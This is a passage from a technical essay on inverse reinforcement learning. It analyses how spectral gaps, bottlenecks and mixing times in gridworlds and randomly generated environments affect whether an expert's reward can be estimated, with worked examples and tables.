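Without the wall, the two 10 × 10 rooms would form an open 10 × 20 grid, whose gap is (1 − cos(π/20))/2 = 0.0062. The wall with one door lowers the gap to at most 0.005. This bound somewhat understates the wall's effect, because the room function jumps from 1 to −1 at the door and a smoother function gives a smaller upper bound.

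Suppose the door is in the middle of the wall, and let f be 0.6 and −0.6 at the two door cells instead of 1 and −1. The jump at the door is then smaller, at the price of small steps between each door cell and its three neighbours, and the bound on the gap falls to 0.0030. Spreading the change over four steps on each side lowers it to 0.0023. In general, smoothing divides the original bound by about

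1 + 2 (1/3 + 1/7 + 1/11 + 1/15 + …),

with one term for each additional step away from the door. The denominators count the pairs of neighbouring cells over which f can spread its change at that distance, and this number grows steadily because the cells at a given distance form a widening arc. The sum therefore grows like a logarithm. The divisor is 2.3 for the four terms used here and only about 4.6 for rooms 1,000 cells wide.

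Levin and Peres analyse a similar example exactly. They take two n × n grids that wrap around at the edges and glue them together at a single cell, so that a walker can change grids only by passing through it. The bottleneck ratio gives a lower bound of (n² − 1)/2 steps on the mixing time. But a single grid already takes order n² steps to mix, because a random walker takes that long to drift across it. Gluing two grids together slows mixing by only a logarithmic factor, to order n² log n steps, because the walker typically takes that long to find the shared cell.

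In three dimensions, a single passage slows mixing much more, by a factor of order n. A random walker still crosses an n × n × n grid in order n² steps, but it needs order n³ steps to find a particular cell, so the glued pair mixes in order n³ steps. Most gridworlds are two-dimensional, so a random walk on a large grid with rooms has a small spectral gap mainly because the grid is large.

### Experts who are going somewhere

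A random walker is a soft-optimal expert whose reward is the same everywhere. An expert with a goal also gives a reversible chain, even though it walks towards the goal, if the reward depends only on the state, moves always succeed and the agent can undo each move. The probability of stepping from s to a neighbour s′ is then proportional to w(s′) = exp(γV(s′)/λ). In the long run the expert makes this step with a frequency proportional to w(s)w(s′), which doesn't change when s and s′ are swapped. An expert who reaches the goal corner spends nearly all its time near it, and every trip away from the corner is as common as the same trip in reverse.

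The chain stops being reversible if the expert is returned to the start each time it reaches the goal, as happens when demonstrations are separate trips. A film of these trips played backwards would show the expert repeatedly walking from the goal to the start. One-way passages such as the slide also break reversibility, and moves with random outcomes generally do too.

Suppose an almost deterministic expert repeats the same trip through the two rooms, taking 12 steps including the return to the start, so that the chain is a loop of 12 states. Its bottleneck ratio is 1/6, because the expert takes six steps to cross any half of the loop. Its gap is 2 sin(π/12) = 0.52, more than three times the ratio, so the classical upper bound fails. This expert goes through the door on every trip, so the door isn't a bottleneck.

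According to *Spectral gaps and mixing rates of primitive matrices* (2026), Cheeger's inequality doesn't apply to nonreversible chains. The usual remedy, due to James Fill, is to study a reversible chain that combines P with its time reversal P*, which is the same chain run backwards. One such combination alternates a step forwards with a step backwards. On the loop, this always returns to the starting state, so the combined chain's gap is zero even though the original chain visits every state in turn. Wübker and Kabluchko (2018), in *L^2-spectral gaps, weak-reversible and very weak-reversible Markov chains*, give a three-state example in which the original chain mixes but the combined one does not. Daniel Paulin's version takes several steps forwards and then equally many backwards, using whichever number of steps gives the best result.

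Chatterjee keeps P itself and replaces the eigenvalue in the classical definition of the gap with a singular value of I − P. The two agree for reversible chains. For every finite chain, Chatterjee then proves that

ratio²/16 ≤ gap ≤ 32 × ratio.

The proof of the upper bound uses averages over time, because it can't rely on the formula for reversible chains. Let A be the set that the expert leaves most slowly. If the expert starts in A, it stays there for about 1/(2 × ratio) steps with probability at least one half. In that case, it has spent all its time so far in A, although the long-run share of time it spends there is at most half. The root-mean-square error of any average over n steps is at most 2/√(gap × n) times the size of the function averaged, so a large gap makes such errors shrink quickly. The gap therefore can't be much larger than the ratio.

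For the lower bound, Chatterjee compares P with a reversible chain, the average of P and P*. In the long run the expert enters any set as often as it leaves it, so the averaged chain has the same bottleneck ratio as P, and the classical inequality limits how small its gap can be. The gap of the original chain can't be much smaller than that of the averaged chain.

Xu (2026), in *Singular-Value Gap of Nonreversible Markov Processes*, shows that it can't be smaller at all, and extends the inequality to processes that jump at random times. A finite chain becomes such a process if its steps occur at random moments, once per unit of time on average. This changes neither I − P nor the bottleneck ratio, so Xu's constants also hold for finite chains. The gap is at least ratio²/2, as in the reversible case, and at most 7.2 times the ratio. However, *Relaxation times of non-reversible Markov processes*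 (2026) points out that averaging a process with its reversal may give a gap of zero even when the original process settles down in a finite time.

These results prove the first step of the hypothesis for every kind of expert. If the expert seldom leaves a set of states that holds at most half the stationary probability, then P − I is nearly singular.

### Slow mixing without a small gap

The hypothesis also mentions slow mixing, which is a different property. Chatterjee calls 1/gap the relaxation time and proves that it is at most a constant times the mixing time, so a chain that mixes quickly can't have a tiny gap. Xu improves the constant to about 3.4 for a mixing threshold of 1/4. With a stricter threshold of 0.1, Chatterjee's constant is about 14 and Xu's is 1.8.

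The converse is weaker. For a chain that stays in place at least half the time in every state, Chatterjee proves that

mixing time ≤ 1 + 12 log(2/μ_min) / gap²,

where μ_min is the smallest stationary probability of any state. For reversible chains that stay put this often, the corresponding bound is log(4/μ_min)/gap, without the square. An example shows that Chatterjee's bound needs the square. On a ring of N cells, let a guard stay put with probability 1/2 and otherwise move one cell clockwise. The gap is sin(π/N), which is of order 1/N. After n steps the guard is about n/2 cells further on, give or take √n/2. To forget where the guard started, the spread √n/2 must become comparable to N, which takes a number of steps of order N².

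With 100 cells, the guard's gap is 0.031. If the guard moved clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, the gap would be 0.00099, about 32 times smaller, although mixing would still take order N² steps. A guard who always moves clockwise has a gap of 0.063 but never mixes, because the starting cell determines every later position.

The gap measures how soon time averages settle. The guard walks round the whole ring in about 2N steps, and by then has spent nearly equal time in every part of it, even though the guard's current position is still predictable. To learn what share of time an expert spends in each room, an observer needs to watch for several relaxation times, which may be much shorter than the mixing time.

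The relaxation time of a walk on a two-dimensional grid can depend on the direction of travel. Chatterjee considers a walker on an N × N grid that wraps around, who moves right with probability p and up otherwise. The mixing time is of order N² for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The relaxation time is also of order N² if p is rational, such as 1/2, but for p = 1/√2 it is of order N^(4/3), because the walker's average path never closes on itself and so covers the grid more evenly.

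### From rewards to values

A positive gap has a direct consequence for rewards. Let g be any function whose average under μ is zero, and consider the equation

(I − P) f = g,

which mathematicians call the Poisson equation. Chatterjee uses the fact that every finite chain with a positive gap has a solution f that averages to zero, with ‖f‖ ≤ ‖g‖ / gap. Xu proves the same for infinite state spaces and for processes in continuous time.

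If g is the expert's reward minus its long-run average, then f(s) is the relative value of s, meaning how much more total reward the expert can expect by starting at s than at a typical state. If the rewards in the two one-state rooms are again 0.1 and −0.1, with ε = 0.01, the relative values are 5 and −5, compared with the 3.4 and −3.4 found earlier for γ = 0.99. The rewards are multiplied by 1/gap, which is 50 here. For the random walker on the 100 × 100 grid, the largest possible factor is about 4,050.

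Without discounting, the earlier series for f becomes g + Pg + P²g + …. Xu notes that this series can fail to converge even when the gap is positive. On the even chessboard, for example, a reward g that changes sign between colours satisfies Pg = −g, so the series is g − g + g − … and does not converge, but the Poisson equation still has the solution f = g/2.

### The gap belongs to the expert

The gap depends on the expert's policy as well as on the layout of the rooms. Suppose again that each of two rooms is a single state, but that the expert moves from left to right with probability a and from right to left with probability b. The gap is then a + b. If the expert has no preference between the rooms and a = b = 0.01, the gap is 0.02. If it prefers the right-hand room, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the gap is 0.501, even though it leaves that room on average only once in a thousand steps.

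The definition of the bottleneck ratio explains the difference. The right-hand room holds 99.8% of the stationary probability, so the ratio excludes the rate of leaving it. The rate of leaving the left-hand room is included, but the expert leaves that room half the time. A door is a bottleneck in this sense only if the expert spends a substantial share of its time on each side and seldom passes through.

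Purposeful movement can have the same effect in a long corridor. One of Xu's examples is equivalent to an endless corridor with a goal at its near end. If the expert steps towards the goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1, the gap is (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 0.4. By comparison, a random walk in a corridor of only 100 cells has a gap of 0.0005. The expert's mixing time is still infinite, because the expert may start arbitrarily far from the goal and take arbitrarily long to reach it.

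These large gaps partly reflect the weighting by the stationary distribution. For the expert who prefers the right-hand room, the left-hand room has a weight of only 0.2%. A function that is 10 on the left and 0 on the right has a weighted size of 0.45, so the gap barely reflects what happens on the left. Demonstrations that all begin in the left-hand room would contain more information about that room than its weight implies, and an agent in a changed environment might spend most of its time there. States that the expert never visits in the long run have no weight.

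The grid figures above therefore apply to an expert with little preference among states. As the entropy bonus shrinks relative to the reward, the expert behaves less like a random walk, and the geometry of the environment alone no longer determines the spectral gap.

### Discounting sets a floor

With a discount factor below 1, I − γP takes the place of I − P, and it can't come arbitrarily close to being singular. Averaging over next states never increases the weighted size of a function, so ‖Pf‖ ≤ ‖f‖ and

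‖(I − γP)f‖ ≥ ‖f‖ − γ‖Pf‖ ≥ (1 − γ)‖f‖.

No singular value of I − γP is below 1 − γ, so a change in the reward changes the value by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much. This factor is the effective horizon. An agent that looks ten steps ahead is unaffected if crossing the environment takes thousands of steps.

For a reversible chain, the most strongly affected function that averages to zero has the factor 1/(1 − γ + γ × gap). For the random walker this gives:

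| Discount factor | Effective horizon | 10 × 10 grid | 30 × 30 grid | 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 29 | 79 | 98 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 39 | 268 | 802 |
| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | 41 | 365 | 4,053 |

The gap is about a hundred times smaller on the 100 × 100 grid than on the 10 × 10 grid, but with γ = 0.9 the factor rises by less than a quarter.

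The same floor limits how much a wall with a single door can raise the factor. With γ = 0.99, putting such a wall across the open 10 × 20 grid raises the factor from 62 to at least 81. With γ = 0.9, the wall raises it from 9.5 to between 9.8 and 10, and even closing the door could not raise it above 10.

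## Do randomly generated environments resemble gridworlds?

The tiny gaps of large grids seem to contradict the main theorem of Zhang and colleagues, who argue that nearly singular transition matrices are rare. They treat the transition matrix of a large environment as random, because it is usually unknown, and study the singular values of a typical matrix. They conclude that rewards remain identifiable in very large state spaces and that poor transfer must have some other cause. This conclusion relies on their flawed rank condition, but the theorem about singular values doesn't. If real environments resembled random matrices, nearly singular ones would be too rare to explain much of the poor transfer.

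### One step to anywhere

Zhang and colleagues draw each row of P by giving each of the |S| possible next states a random weight from the exponential distribution with mean 1, then dividing the weights by their total. The row then follows the flat Dirichlet distribution, which is uniform over all probability distributions on the next states. *The Dirichlet Markov Ensemble* (Chafaï, 2007) proves that drawing every row independently in this way gives the uniform distribution over all transition matrices of that size.

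According to the theorem, one singular value of P − I is then zero and, with high probability, all the others lie within about |S|^(−1/4) of 1 as |S| grows. This margin is 0.18 for 900 states and 0.14 for 2,500.

This is because every state can lead to every other in a single step. With 900 states, even the most likely next state has a probability of only 0.8% on average. Let f be a function of the state whose values average to zero. Its expected value one step later, Pf, is a weighted average of all 900 values, in which the high and low ones nearly cancel, leaving about 1/√900, or a thirtieth, of the typical size of f. So Pf is almost zero and (I − P)f is almost f. Each step is close to drawing a state at random, with some more likely than others, and after two steps the starting state hardly matters.

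The spectral gap is closer to 1 than the theorem guarantees. The theorem's error term of |S|^(−1/4) arises because Zhang and colleagues replace P with a symmetric matrix in the proof. Bordenave, Caputo and Chafaï (2008), in *Circular Law Theorem for Random Markov Matrices*, had already shown that the second-largest singular value of such a P is about 2/√|S|. The gap is therefore at least about 0.93 for 900 states and 0.96 for 2,500.

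Zhang and colleagues also simulated matrices of these two sizes. In each case one singular value of P − I was zero and the rest were close to 1.

### Obstacles

Walls make some transitions in a maze impossible, so Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to an observer who knows which transitions these are. They set a fixed share of one row's entries to zero and draw the rest from the flat Dirichlet distribution. The singular values stay near 1 because the altered row still spreads its probability over many states. They remark that the argument also covers changes of any fixed rank, and even a rank that grows like a very small power of |S|.

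Their simulations of a two-dimensional maze with one or two barriers gave similar results, but some singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers' total width increased. They explain that a wide barrier is no longer a low-rank change. In their conclusion, they describe the low-rank requirement as a limitation of the theory and leave higher ranks to future work.

Low rank isn't enough to protect the gap, however. Suppose there are two rooms with |S|/2 states each. At every step the agent lands on a random state of its current room with probability 1 − ε, and on a random state of the other room with probability ε. If u is 1 in the left-hand room and −1 in the right-hand one, then

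P(s′ | s) = 1/|S| + (1 − 2ε) u(s) u(s′) / |S|.

The first term is the perfectly even matrix, and the second has rank one. One singular value of I − P is 0, one is 2ε, and the rest are 1. With 900 states and ε = 0.001, 898 singular values equal 1, but the gap is only 0.002. A low-rank change can move only a few singular values away from 1, but moving one close to 0 is enough to make the matrix nearly singular. The theorem requires the change to be small in size as well as in rank, and a bottleneck between two large rooms is not small in size.

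### How far a grid is from the random model

Each state in a gridworld has at most five successors (itself and its four neighbours), so on a 30 × 30 grid at least 895 of the 900 entries in each row of P are zero. For an agent that moves at random, the difference between P and the perfectly even matrix has rank 870, which puts even a grid without walls far outside the theorem's scope. The singular values of I − P range from 0 to almost 2, and only 271 of them lie within 0.18 of 1, compared with 899 if the theorem applied.

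The agent also has less control in the random model than in a gridworld. An action that the expert takes a quarter of the time has at most about a 3% chance of leading to any particular state, since the average over all actions is below 1%. Suppose there are two actions, each with its own flat Dirichlet row over 900 states, and rewards vary between states by about λ. The expected next values under the two actions then typically differ by only about 0.05λ, so the expert chooses the better action about 51% of the time. As the number of states grows, the spectral gap approaches 1 and the choice probabilities become even closer to equal, as on the wheel of fortune.

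Zhang and colleagues justify the flat Dirichlet distribution as a description of ignorance. *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses it in the same way, for a learner that knows nothing about the transitions, but calls this the "inaccurate case" because the test environments come from a different distribution. An observer who knows only that the environment is a maze knows that nearly all the entries of P are zero, and treating all matrices as equally likely ignores this knowledge.

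### Sparse transitions and sparse rewards

A more realistic generator would limit the number of successors. The usual one is Garnet, which picks b next states at random for each state and action. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) describes Garnet environments as abstract but representative of practical problems. Its environments split the probability randomly among the b states and have rewards in only 10% of all states.

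The number b controls how sparse the transitions are, and the 10% controls how sparse the rewards are. These are independent, since a wheel of fortune may have a single winning slot and a grid may have a different reward in every cell. Sparse rewards affect the gap only through the expert's policy. Sparsity can also help with identification by giving a reason to prefer some of the rewards that fit the behaviour over others. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes such assumptions about the sparsity and rank of the reward and tests them on 5 × 5 gridworlds.

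Sparse transitions make an environment more like a grid, and *STARC* (2023), which compares ways of measuring the difference between two rewards, generates them for realism. Their effect on the singular values of P in large environments depends on whether the share or the number of successors is fixed. The 2008 theorem on random Markov matrices also covers weights that are zero with a fixed probability. If 90% of the weights are zero, the second-largest singular value of P is about 8.7/√|S| instead of 2/√|S|. It still tends to zero as the environment grows, because the number of successors per state grows too, whereas in a grid that number stays at four or five.

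### Random links and local links

Having a small, fixed number of successors per state doesn't make the gap small if those successors are chosen at random. Bordenave, Caputo and Salez (2016), in *Cutoff at the "entropic time" for sparse Markov chains*, proved that such a chain mixes after about log |S| / H steps, where H is the average entropy of a row of the transition matrix. With four equally likely successors, H is log 4, so mixing takes about five steps for 900 states and seven for 10,000. A random walk on a grid with the same number of states needs at least 253 and 2,809 steps, respectively.

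The difference comes from how many states an agent can reach in a few moves. Five moves with four choices each make 1,024 paths. In a random graph with far more states than that, most of these paths end in different states. On a grid they end in at most 36 cells, because moving left and then up leads to the same cell as moving up and then left.

Random graphs of this kind are usually expanders, meaning that the number of links leaving any set of at most half the states is at least a fixed fraction of the set's size. The bottleneck ratio and the gap therefore both have a positive lower limit. If every state has four two-way links placed at random, a theorem of Joel Friedman implies that the gap is close to 1 − 2√3/4 ≈ 0.13, however many states there are. For one-way links, *The Spectral Gap of Sparse Random Digraphs* (2017) and *A second eigenvalue lower bound for the directed configuration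 model* (2026) study the second-largest eigenvalue of P. When every state has d successors, its size is about 1/√d, or one half for d = 4, regardless of the number of states.

| How the states are linked | Gap, 900 states | Gap, 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| every state to every other, flat Dirichlet | at least 0.93 | at least 0.98 |
| four two-way links per state, placed at random | about 0.13 | about 0.13 |
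| square grid | 0.0027 | 0.00025 |

Cutting the number of successors per state from 900 to four reduces the spectral gap by a factor of about seven. Rearranging the four links into a grid reduces it by a further factor of about 50 with 900 states and about 500 with 10,000 states.

Randomly generated environments can have spectral gaps as small as a grid's when links join only nearby states, because a walker then has to cross the space in small steps. Haaland and Šarković (2025), in *Mixing time of the random walk on the giant component*, scatter n points at random in a d-dimensional space that wraps around at the edges, and link points that are closer together than a fixed distance. They prove that the relaxation time and the mixing time of a random walk on the largest connected part are both of order n^(2/d). In two dimensions the gap is therefore of order 1/n, as on a grid, even though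 the positions and the number of links per point are random. *Mixing time and isoperimetry in random geometric graphs* (2025) determines the order of the mixing time for points in a cube, which has edges, as most gridworlds do.

A few long-range links can undo much of this effect. *Improved Mixing Rates of Directed Cycles with Additional Sparse Interconnections* (2023) adds random shortcuts to a ring. If the walker moves in both directions, the spectral gap is at most of order 1/L², where L is the typical distance between shortcuts. If it moves in only one direction, the gap is at least about 1/L, apart from logarithmic factors. In both cases, the gap depends much more on L than on the length of the ring.

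Restarts have a similar effect. Suppose a random walker on the 100 × 100 grid jumps to a random cell with probability 0.01 at each step, as it would if episodes lasted 100 steps on average and each started in a random cell. The gap rises from 0.00025 to 0.0102, about 40 times as much, even though the grid's layout is unchanged. A gap computed from a record of many short episodes therefore depends heavily on whether the jumps between episodes are counted as transitions.

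Distances also matter to an expert that doesn't move at random. The shortest route between opposite corners of a 30 × 30 grid takes 58 moves, while most pairs of states in a random graph with 900 states and four successors per state are only a few moves apart. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) measured the diameter of empty rooms in MiniGrid, a family of gridworlds. The diameter is the expected number of steps the best policy needs to travel between the two states hardest to connect. In these rooms, it grew almost linearly with the number of states.

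### What random benchmarks can test

Many experiments in reinforcement learning use environments from these generators. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) draws the transition probabilities for each state and action from a flat Dirichlet distribution, and also uses Garnet environments and a chain. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) uses a 20-state dense Dirichlet matrix, a 20-state Garnet matrix and a ten-state one-way cycle. Only the cycle has a spatial layout, but its gap is 2 sin(π/10) = 0.62, so it isn't nearly singular either.

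*Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that Garnet environments generally mix more slowly when the number of actions and b are small. Experimenters therefore have some control over mixing, but with random successors the mixing time still grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The environments are also often very small. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), which calls Garnet a widely used benchmark, runs it with 10 states and 5 actions.

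Randomly generated benchmarks can test whether an algorithm works on varied transition laws. They can't show whether slow mixing harms inverse reinforcement learning, because almost none of the environments mix slowly. A learned reward that transfers well between two Garnet environments may still fail to transfer between two mazes, and if it transfers badly between the Garnet environments, a bottleneck is unlikely to be the cause. Villin and colleagues test their method on random decision processes with 20 states and on mazes with 49 states and randomly placed walls. Comparing the two would still not isolate the effect of the spectral gap, because they also differ in size, rewards and how the experimenters chose the environments.

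Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, describe a fairer random model, built to train a general-purpose learner. It arranges the states in a chain, a grid, a mesh or no layout, and a state's successors are usually its nearest neighbours. Separate settings control how random the moves are and what share of state-action pairs have a reward. The environments have at most a few dozen states, and Zighem and Vie warn that if a learner is trained on environments with about 50 states, the spectral gaps will be different in environments with 500.

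To test the effect of the gap itself, an experimenter could start with a 30 × 30 grid and repeatedly swap the endpoints of two randomly chosen links. This keeps the number of states, links per state and rewards the same, while the gap for a random walker rises from 0.0027 towards 0.13. Swapping links also shortens the routes to the goal, which would change the expert's policy, so P and its gap would have to be recomputed after each round of swaps. The two-room model with crossing probability ε avoids the change in layout, since ε alone sets the gap for a given number of states, but its agent needs actions for choosing where to go within a room and when to leave.

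## Does a bottleneck make the reward harder to estimate?

The second step of the hypothesis is that a nearly singular P − I leaves the reward nearly unidentified. Testing this requires measuring how much an expert's behaviour reveals about each possible change in the reward, and two papers from 2026 use the same measure.

### The information matrix

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a), and the observer wants to estimate the weights. This form can describe any reward that depends only on the state if each cell has its own feature, equal to 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere.

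The feature advantage Aᵢ(s, a) is how much more of feature i the expert expects to collect if it takes action a in state s than it expects on average over its actions there. A step towards a cell usually has a positive advantage for that cell's feature, and a step away usually has a negative one. If the choice of action makes no difference to the expected amount, the advantage is zero.

These advantages determine how behaviour responds to the reward. Since log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ, raising θᵢ slightly changes log π(a | s) at the rate Aᵢ(s, a)/λ. The information matrix H averages the products of the advantages over the expert's trajectories:

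Hᵢⱼ = (1/λ) × expected sum over t of Aᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) Aⱼ(sₜ, aₜ).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that H is the curvature of a standard inverse reinforcement learning loss. For each trajectory, this loss is the highest expected total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve, minus the reward that the trajectory collects. The trajectory's reward is linear in the weights and adds no curvature, so H doesn't depend on which trajectories the observer sees. H is also λ times the Fisher information matrix, the standard measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. Villin and colleagues call H the information that an environment provides.

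The curvature in a direction is zero exactly when changing the weights in that direction leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged. These directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so observing a soft-optimal expert with different goals wouldn't help determine the weights along them either. Villin and colleagues attribute these directions to potential shaping and to reward changes in states the agent can't reach.

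### What the 1/n rate guarantees

The 1/n rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved rests on several assumptions. The features are known and bounded, every episode has the same finite number of steps, and the n demonstrations are independent. Every direction must have positive curvature (otherwise the guarantee covers only the directions that do). The squared error of the estimated weights, weighted by H, is then with high probability at most of order

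d*/n + B²/(κn²),

apart from logarithmic factors. B is a bound on the features' total over a trajectory, and κ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The number d*, called the effective dimension, is λd if the expert is soft-optimal and moves always succeed. The bound applies once n exceeds a threshold that grows at least in proportion to 1/κ. If the expert isn't soft-optimal, the error refers to the best-fitting weights instead of the true ones.

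The paper also proves that when the expert is soft-optimal and moves always succeed, no estimator can improve on the order λd/n. Earlier bounds for this kind of inverse reinforcement learning shrank only as 1/√n, though they applied to the loss rather than the weights.

Weighting by H matters for the hypothesis because, close to the best-fitting weights, the weighted error is within constant factors of the divergence between the trajectories that the two sets of weights produce. The theorem therefore guarantees good imitation in the original environment but allows large reward errors where they hardly affect behaviour there.

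### One door, one decision

Neither paper applies the matrix to a bottleneck. The following calculation, which is new here, does so for a very simple door.

An agent is on the left or right side of a wall. At each step it stands at the door with probability w, regardless of what happened before. It can choose "cross" or "stay", but away from the door both actions leave it on its current side. The reward per step is θ on the right side and zero on the left. The observer knows everything except θ.

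Let D be the difference in value between being on the right and being on the left, before it is known whether the agent is at the door. An agent on the right earns θ now. With probability 1 − w it is away from the door, so it will still be on the right at the next step, where the advantage is again D. With probability w it is at the door, where an agent on either side can choose which side to be on next, so being on the right has no further advantage. Hence

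D = θ + γ(1 − w)D, which gives D = θ / (1 − γ + γw).

An agent at the door compares being on the right at the next step with being on the left, a difference worth γD. If it chooses the right with probability p, then log(p/(1 − p)) = γD/λ. The Fisher information in a choice between two options is p(1 − p) times the square of the rate at which these log-odds change with θ. That rate is γ/(λ(1 − γ + γw)), and a choice occurs on a fraction w of the steps. When θ is close to zero, p is close to 1/2, and the information per step is

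wγ² / (4λ²(1 − γ + γw)²).

The agent moves from left to right with probability wp per step and from right to left with probability w(1 − p). If only its side counts as the state, the spectral gap is the sum of these, which is w. A narrow door therefore makes P − I nearly singular, and by the hypothesis it should make θ hard to estimate. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the results are:

| Probability w of being at the door | Value difference D, per unit of θ | Information per step | Steps for a standard error of 0.001 |
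|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 2,080,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 2.06 | 485,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 6.19 | 162,000 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 2.03 | 493,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.24 | 4,160,000 |

At first, narrowing the door makes the reward easier to estimate. With w = 0.5, the agent can change sides at almost any time, so a wrong choice loses little reward and it chooses almost at random. With w = 0.01, it may have to wait a hundred steps or more before it can change sides. It makes a fiftieth as many choices, but each contains about 640 times as much information about θ.

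This stops once the time between crossings exceeds the effective horizon of about 100 steps. The information is greatest at w = (1 − γ)/γ, about 0.0101, when the agent reaches the door about once in 99 steps. At smaller w, discounting keeps the stakes from rising much further, because D can't exceed 100θ, while the number of choices keeps falling in proportion to w.

As γ approaches 1, the information approaches 1/(4λ²w), so in this limit halving the width of the door doubles the information. For θ near zero, the prediction is therefore reversed, and the reward becomes easier to estimate as P − I gets closer to singular.

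Random transitions can increase the amount of data needed, depending on the method. An algorithm can estimate θ by matching the average time the expert spends on the right, but this time also depends on when the agent, by chance, reaches the door. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the variance of such totals into a part due to actions and a part due to random transitions. For the door, with long episodes and no discounting, the total variance is 2 − w times the part due to actions. Matching the average time therefore takes at most twice as much data as fitting the choices, which doesn't change the pattern in the table. For larger problems, however, fitting the choices under random transitions can be nonconvex, which makes the best fit hard to find.

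### From values to rewards

A reward is nearly unidentified only if very different rewards fit nearly the same behaviour. The hypothesis is wrong because a nearly singular P − I creates a different kind of near-ambiguity, in which very different value functions belong to nearly equal rewards.

The theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that once the observer knows the policy, the value function determines the reward. With a state-only reward, the observer can estimate differences in value from the expert's choices and then convert them into rewards. The conversion multiplies by I − γP, which shrinks errors in the directions where this matrix is nearly singular. Ill-conditioning is harmful in the reverse calculation, from rewards to values, because a small error in the reward can become a large error in the values. An agent does this calculation when it plans in a new environment.

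A narrower door always makes the value difference D harder to estimate, because the information about D is wγ²/(4λ²) per step. Converting D into θ multiplies the error by 1 − γ + γw, which is 0.505 for w = 0.5 and 0.0199 for w = 0.01. As the door narrows from the first width to the second, this factor falls faster than the error in D grows, so the error in θ shrinks.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any environment. If a state-only reward changes by a small amount b, the values change by f = (I − γP)⁻¹b. The Fisher information about b per step is then

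(γ²/λ²) × average over states of the variance, across the expert's actions, of E[f(s′) | s, a].

The information is zero exactly when every action gives f the same expected next value, which is Cao and colleagues' condition for a change in the reward that behaviour can't reveal. A bottleneck makes f larger for a given b but makes the choices that affect f rarer, and the information depends on the product of these two effects.

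The formula is easy to evaluate for a random walker on an open grid, a soft-optimal expert that gets the same reward everywhere. Every change in the reward is a sum of patterns that P multiplies by a number ρ between −1 and 1. If moves always succeed, a pattern of root-mean-square size 1 has information

γ²(1 − ρ²) / (λ²(1 − γρ)²) per step.

The slowest pattern, a cosine falling from one wall to the opposite wall, has ρ = 1 − gap. At the other extreme is a pattern that resembles a chessboard, with ρ close to −1. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 1:

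| Grid | Information, slowest pattern | Information, chessboard-like pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 30 × 30 | 33 | 0.0027 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.6 | 0.00024 |

A pattern with ρ = 0, whose expected value one step later is zero everywhere, has information 0.98. Even on the 100 × 100 grid, the slowest pattern is easier to estimate than this one, which doesn't persist. The chessboard-like pattern, whose singular value is close to 2, needs about 19,000 times as many steps as the slowest pattern for the same accuracy.

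Larger grids make the reward harder to estimate, because the information in both patterns falls and a reward with a separate number for each cell has 10,000 weights instead of 100. But these effects don't support the hypothesis, because the directions with small singular values are not the most affected.

Building a wall with one door in the middle across an open 10 × 20 grid can make the slowest pattern in the reward harder or easier to estimate, depending on the expert's discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the wall lowers the information about this pattern from 46 to at most 30, because the open grid's spectral gap of 0.0062 is already below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.999, the same wall raises the information from 240 to at least 420.

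### Rarely visited states

Information can also be low because the expert seldom visits the states where its choices would reveal something about the reward. Cao and colleagues assume that every state appears infinitely often when they recover the policy by counting actions. In their extreme finite-horizon example, the agent leaves its starting state immediately and can never return, so adding any amount to that state's reward does not change its behavior.

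*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) analyses how many demonstrations it takes to observe every state that a deterministic expert visits. The number depends on how likely a demonstration is to include the rarest of these states. If there are 50 states and the rarest appears in one demonstration in a thousand, about 6,900 demonstrations are enough to see all 50 with 95% confidence. One visit to a state is enough to learn what a deterministic expert does there, but estimating how often a soft-optimal expert takes each action requires repeated visits.

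Some guarantees depend explicitly on coverage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a reference policy to pick one reward from those that fit the behaviour. Its bound on the reward error requires that the expert take the reference policy's actions often enough and that the data cover the states this policy visits in the long run. The bound multiplies the error in estimating the expert's policy by 1/(1 − γ) and by constants that describe the coverage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not need uniform coverage for their 1/n rate, because their error measure gives little weight to reward changes that matter only in rarely visited states.

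Coverage can be poor even without a bottleneck. In the two-room example, the expert walks to the goal corner and stays there, so one long record contains little data from the left-hand room. Starting more episodes in that room would help, but widening the door wouldn't. Even in a single room, an expert that walks straight to its goal rarely visits cells away from its route.

An observer can still learn something about a room the expert never enters. If the expert regularly passes the door without going in, the observer learns that the room as a whole isn't worth visiting. This puts an upper limit on the value of entering the room, but the observer can't learn how the reward varies among the cells inside, because the expert makes no choices there.

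An expert with no reachable goal may reveal more about ordinary cells than one that succeeds. In tests, Villin and colleagues' method for choosing informative environments often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If the rest of the maze was open, the expert acted at random, which showed that all the reachable cells had the same reward. This demonstration gives no information about the rewards of the blocked goals, so it is useful only alongside other demonstrations.

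### Nearly deterministic experts

The figures in the door table assume θ is close to zero and the expert chooses the two sides about equally often. If the expert clearly prefers one side, the factor p(1 − p) falls below 1/4. It falls much further when the door is narrow, because more depends on each choice.

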